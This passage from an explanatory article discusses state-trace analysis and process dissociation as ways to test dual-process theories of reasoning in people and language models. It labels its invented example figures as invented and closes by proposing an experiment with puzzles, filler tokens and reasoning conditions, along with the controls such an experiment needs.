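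The pattern to look for is both scores rising in one comparison and moving in opposite directions in another, because a single underlying quantity can't produce both results.

### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis is a way to look for that pattern. The researcher records two measures, such as accuracy with a short time limit and accuracy with no limit, across the same set of conditions. Each condition becomes a point on a graph with one measure on each axis. If one underlying quantity drives both measures, and each measure rises whenever that quantity does, all the points must lie on a single rising curve. The rising curve can have any shape, so the method doesn't need the assumption about equal steps.

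Syllogisms show how this works. The first column below, reproduced from Evans and Stanovich, gives the share of people who accepted each kind of argument as valid in experiments from 1983. The second column contains invented figures for people in a hurry.

| Argument | Accepted, 1983 | Accepted in a hurry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | 15% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56% | 35% |
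| Invalid, believable | 71% | 78% |
| Valid, believable | 89% | 86% |

Validity raises acceptance by 32 points in the first column and 14 in the second, averaged over the two levels of believability. Believability raises it by 47 points in the first column and 57 in the second. Evans and Stanovich count this pattern, in which pressure weakens the effect of logic and strengthens the effect of belief, as strong evidence of two processes. But both columns rise from top to bottom, so when they are plotted against each other, one rising curve passes through all four points. A single quantity, such as how convincing an argument seems, could produce both columns.

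Only the two middle rows could have ruled out a single rising curve. The first row has to be lowest and the last row highest as long as validity and believability both make people more willing to accept an argument. But the order of the middle rows depends on whether logic or belief has more influence. If unhurried people had accepted valid, unbelievable arguments more often than invalid, believable ones, and hurried people had done the reverse, no single rising curve would have fit.

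Stephens and colleagues plotted the results of a 2005 time-pressure experiment that Evans and Stanovich cite, and the points fell very close to a single rising curve. Real points never lie exactly on a curve, so the researchers also used a statistical test. It finds the set of points closest to the data that keeps the same order on both measures, then generates many artificial data sets in which a single rising curve does hold. If the real data fit worse than nearly all of the artificial ones, one underlying quantity isn't enough to explain them.

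They re-examined nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as experimental evidence, along with 28 papers on how people learn categories. Much of the support for two types of reasoning disappeared, as did most of the evidence for two systems of category learning. *The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) likewise concluded from three experiments that a single process can explain both how people judge whether a conclusion is likely and how they judge whether it must follow.

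A single curve doesn't prove that there is only one process, because the experiment may have had too few conditions, or none that set the two processes against each other. A manipulation that affects just one of the measures is also consistent with a single curve, since the curve can be flat in places.

Points that miss the curve don't prove that there are two processes either, because the method counts the quantities that vary, not the systems behind them. *State-trace analysis* examines whether a connectionist network, a simple relative of today's language models, has dissociable processes. In any network, one set of weights can combine evidence and habit, and a prompt might increase the influence of evidence and, separately, reduce that of habit. Two quantities would then vary within one process. Evans and Stanovich accept a similar limit on their own evidence, agreeing that conflict between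 logic and belief shows only that two things influence the answer.

### Process dissociation

Process dissociation is meant to measure two influences separately, not to determine how many there are. Psychologists first developed it to study memory. It compares answers to conflict items with answers to no-conflict items.

The method assumes that a controlled process decides the answer with probability *C*, and that it always gives the correct one. If control fails, habit produces the tempting answer with probability *H*. On a no-conflict item, both routes lead to the correct answer:

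P(correct, no-conflict) = *C* + (1 − *C*)*H*

On a conflict item, the model gives the lure only if control fails and habit takes over:

P(lure, conflict) = (1 − *C*)*H*

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *C*, and the second then gives *H*:

*C* = P(correct, no-conflict) − P(lure, conflict)

*H* = P(lure, conflict) / (1 − *C*)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model that answers directly gets 95 percent of no-conflict items right and gives the lure on 35 percent of conflict items. So *C* = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and *H* = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. When the same model reasons first, it gets 99 percent of no-conflict items right and gives the lure on 9 percent of conflict items. Now *C* = 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, and *H* = 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90.

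On these figures, reasoning raised control from 0.60 to 0.90 and hardly changed the habit. That would fit a default-interventionist theory, in which the tempting answer stays just as strong and reasoning overrides it more often. The lure rate fell from 35 to 9 percent, but that drop alone could equally have meant that the habit had weakened.

This reading depends on several assumptions:

- Control and habit work independently, and each is equally strong on both kinds of item.
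- Control never produces the lure.
- Habit matters only when control fails.

Language models may well violate the second assumption. For example, o1-preview reached its wrong answers to altered puzzles through written reasoning, but process dissociation would count those answers as habit.

*H* also becomes unreliable when a model is very accurate. In the example with reasoning, if accuracy on no-conflict items were 98 percent instead of 99, *H* would fall from 0.90 to 0.82. If accuracy were 100 percent, *H* would rise to 1.00. A one-point difference in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance, could therefore change the estimate enough to support opposite conclusions.

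The largest problem is that the equations give values for *C* and *H* even if there is only one process. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the model adds up two influences, *E* for the evidence and *B* for the habit. The margin in favour of the correct answer is *E* + *B* on no-conflict items, where the influences agree, and *E* − *B* on conflict items, where they oppose each other. With *E* = 1.78 and *B* = 1.16, this sum gives the direct scores in the example, 95 percent correct on no-conflict items and 35 percent lures on conflict items. With *E* = 3.45 and *B* = 1.14, it gives the scores after reasoning. The evidence nearly doubles and the habit barely changes, so the sum produces both sets of scores without a separate controlled process.

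Process dissociation therefore can't show by itself that two processes are involved, but it is useful for describing the effects of reasoning once other evidence has shown that they are.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, not an existing study. It uses both methods and tries to create a condition in which the two influences on an answer could change places.

The test would use new puzzles with two possible answers. In one example, algae cover a pond completely after 48 days. If the covered area doubles every day, the pond is half covered on day 47. If the area grows from nothing by the same amount every day, it is half covered on day 24. A model that recognises the famous doubling puzzle will tend to answer 47 both times, so the doubling version is the no-conflict item and the steady-growth version is the conflict item, with 47 as its lure. A full set would need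 many different kinds of puzzle, because a model could learn a shortcut for one kind.

The experiment would vary three other things:

- **Lure strength.** With a strong lure, the wording stays close to the famous puzzle. With a weak lure, the same problem appears in an unfamiliar setting, such as a warehouse that fills with crates. Researchers can check the strength by leaving out the sentence about growth and recording how much the model prefers 47 to 24.
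- **Time to think.** The model answers directly, answers directly after filler tokens, or reasons in writing first.
- **Redirection.** Half of the prompts tell the model to take the description of the growth literally. The other half contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so that extra text can't explain the difference.

With two levels of lure strength, two kinds of item, three ways of answering, and redirection present or absent, there are 24 combinations.

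Written reasoning gives a model both room to compute and a written record. The filler condition gives it only the room to compute, so if filler changes the model's answers in the same way as reasoning does, the written record can't be the reason.

For direct answers, researchers can calculate the margin between the two answers from the model's probabilities. After written reasoning, that margin is much less informative, because the model has usually already stated an answer and mostly copies it. A better measure then is how often the model reaches each answer when it reasons about the same question 20 or more times. For the state-trace plot, researchers would use accuracy for both direct and reasoned answers, since the curve can have any shape.

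### What each hypothesis predicts

The most informative comparison is between conflict items that have a strong lure and an instruction to read literally, and conflict items that have a weak lure and no such instruction. These correspond to the two middle rows in the syllogism table. If those rows changed order, the results would no longer fit the curve.

If direct answers are automatic, the strength of the lure should matter a great deal to them and the instruction should matter little. If written reasoning is a different, controllable kind of process, the instruction should matter a great deal to it and the lure should matter less. The order of the two sets should therefore reverse once the model can reason. These invented scores show what that would look like, next to a result that needs only one underlying quantity:

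| Conflict items | Direct answers correct | With reasoning, two kinds of process | With reasoning, one quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lure, no instruction | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Strong lure, instruction | 30% | 95% | 80% |
| Weak lure, no instruction | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Weak lure, instruction | 70% | 97% | 95% |

In the second column of figures, the middle two of the four rows have changed places. In the third, the rows stay in the same order, though reasoning greatly improves the scores. A change of order is evidence about how many processes there are, but a large improvement in accuracy is not.

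**The hypothesis of two kinds of process** predicts the reversal. It also predicts that answers after filler will keep the order of direct answers, even if they are more accurate, because filler doesn't let the model store a rule and apply it step by step. Finding the same order in all three ways of answering would count against the hypothesis, provided the experiment was precise enough to detect a reversal. So would a reversal with filler alone, since more computation would then have been enough to produce it.

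If a chain of thought is **one process repeated**, researchers should be able to predict how it will behave from its separate steps. Suppose a puzzle takes six steps, and the model gets each one right 98 percent of the time when asked about it alone. The whole chain should then succeed 0.98⁶, or 89 percent, of the time. If a strong lure affects only the choice of method and lowers accuracy on that step to 70 percent, the chain should succeed 0.70 × 0.98⁵, or 63 percent, of the time.

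If the model in fact solved 90 percent of the puzzles with a strong lure, its written reasoning would involve something that the isolated steps don't explain, such as noticing that it had chosen the wrong method. A supporter of the one-process view could reply that noticing an error is just another step. That is reasonable if the researchers also measure how often the model notices such an error when asked about it alone, and include that rate in the prediction before they see the results. If the prediction were still wrong for many kinds of puzzle, the one-process hypothesis would be hard to defend.

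The continuum hypothesis holds that answers differ only in how much computation goes into them. If so, direct answers, answers after filler, and answers after short or long reasoning should all keep the four rows in the same order, and the effect of the instruction should grow gradually as the model uses more tokens. To test this, the researchers would add several limits on reasoning length. A reversal in the order of the rows would count against the hypothesis. So would an effect that was absent from direct answers, appeared in full once the model could write a few words, and then stayed the same.

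A sudden rise in confidence during one chain of thought would not show whether the model uses one process or two, and neither would a gradual change in an average. The researchers should therefore also check each question separately, to see whether repeated attempts at it shift together or divide into two groups.

The first two hypotheses could both pass. If the order reversed and the separate steps still predicted the whole chain, the model would have one mechanism whose behaviour changes in kind when it can store text. Evans and Stanovich could call that Type 2 thinking, and Leibo and colleagues could call it repeated pattern completion, while agreeing on every measurement.

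The results could also differ between tasks, as the effects of reasoning do. If researchers found a reversal on altered puzzles, they would have to repeat the experiment with syllogisms or factual questions before generalising.

### Controls

Several earlier experiments were hard to interpret because they lacked one of the following controls.

- **Unseen items.** The researchers should write the questions themselves and keep them private until testing is over. They can also give a model the first part of each question and ask it to continue the text, as in the riddle experiment, to check that it hasn't memorised the rest.
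- **Verified absence of reasoning.** To keep reasoning from leaking into the visible answer, the researchers should leave the model room for only the answer itself. They should also confirm that it used no hidden reasoning tokens.
- **Realised reasoning tokens.** The analysis should use the number of tokens the model actually wrote, not the limit it was given.
- **Several wordings.** Each instruction needs several versions, and the result should hold across most of them, because wording alone can change a model's accuracy as much as it did in the ink-colour test.
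- **Room to improve.** If a model gets nearly everything right, the order of the conditions depends on a handful of errors. The researchers should adjust the difficulty on a separate set of questions first. Choosing the final questions by how the model scored on those same questions would select some of them by luck.
- **Enough items.** With 100 questions in each condition, the difference between scores of 30 and 60 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. With 400 questions it is about 3. Asking the same question many times measures that question more precisely but doesn't show that the result applies to others.

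The experiment uses answers and their probabilities instead of readings from inside the model, partly because a probe may detect the model's next word rather than its final decision. For closed models that don't provide probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking for the direct answer many times. They could also use a version of Wang's interference measure to follow the direct answers more closely.

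The researchers should also decide in advance how large a reversal would matter. If they choose 10 points, a result consistent with anything from no reversal to a 15-point reversal should count as undecided. Otherwise, supporters of the one-process theory could count every small experiment that found no reversal as evidence for their view. In a useful example from research on people, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018, *Are there two processes in reasoning?*) wrote out a set of one-process and two-process theories as explicit mathematical models and tested each against the same data, so that neither side could adjust its predictions afterwards.

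It would also help to try the experiment on networks whose design is already known. In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) built a very small network with separate paths for intuition and deliberation, and trained both to predict how people answer 64 syllogisms. Both paths receive the question, but the deliberation path doesn't receive the intuition path's output. On syllogisms left out of the training, the deliberation path's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the intuition path.

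An ordinary single-path network reached 0.71, and with only five rounds of testing, the deliberation path's advantage over it was not statistically reliable (*p* = .19). The deliberation path also had 470 adjustable numbers to the intuition path's 165, so its advantage over intuition may be partly due to size. How well a network's answers matched people's was therefore a poor guide to whether it had one path or two.

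*Path-Lock Expert*, which has separate weights in each layer for thinking and not thinking, would be a better comparison for a full-sized language model. Researchers could run the whole experiment on it and on the ordinary version trained on the same data. If both produced the same pattern, the experiment would be measuring what the two versions learned in training, not whether they used separate weights.
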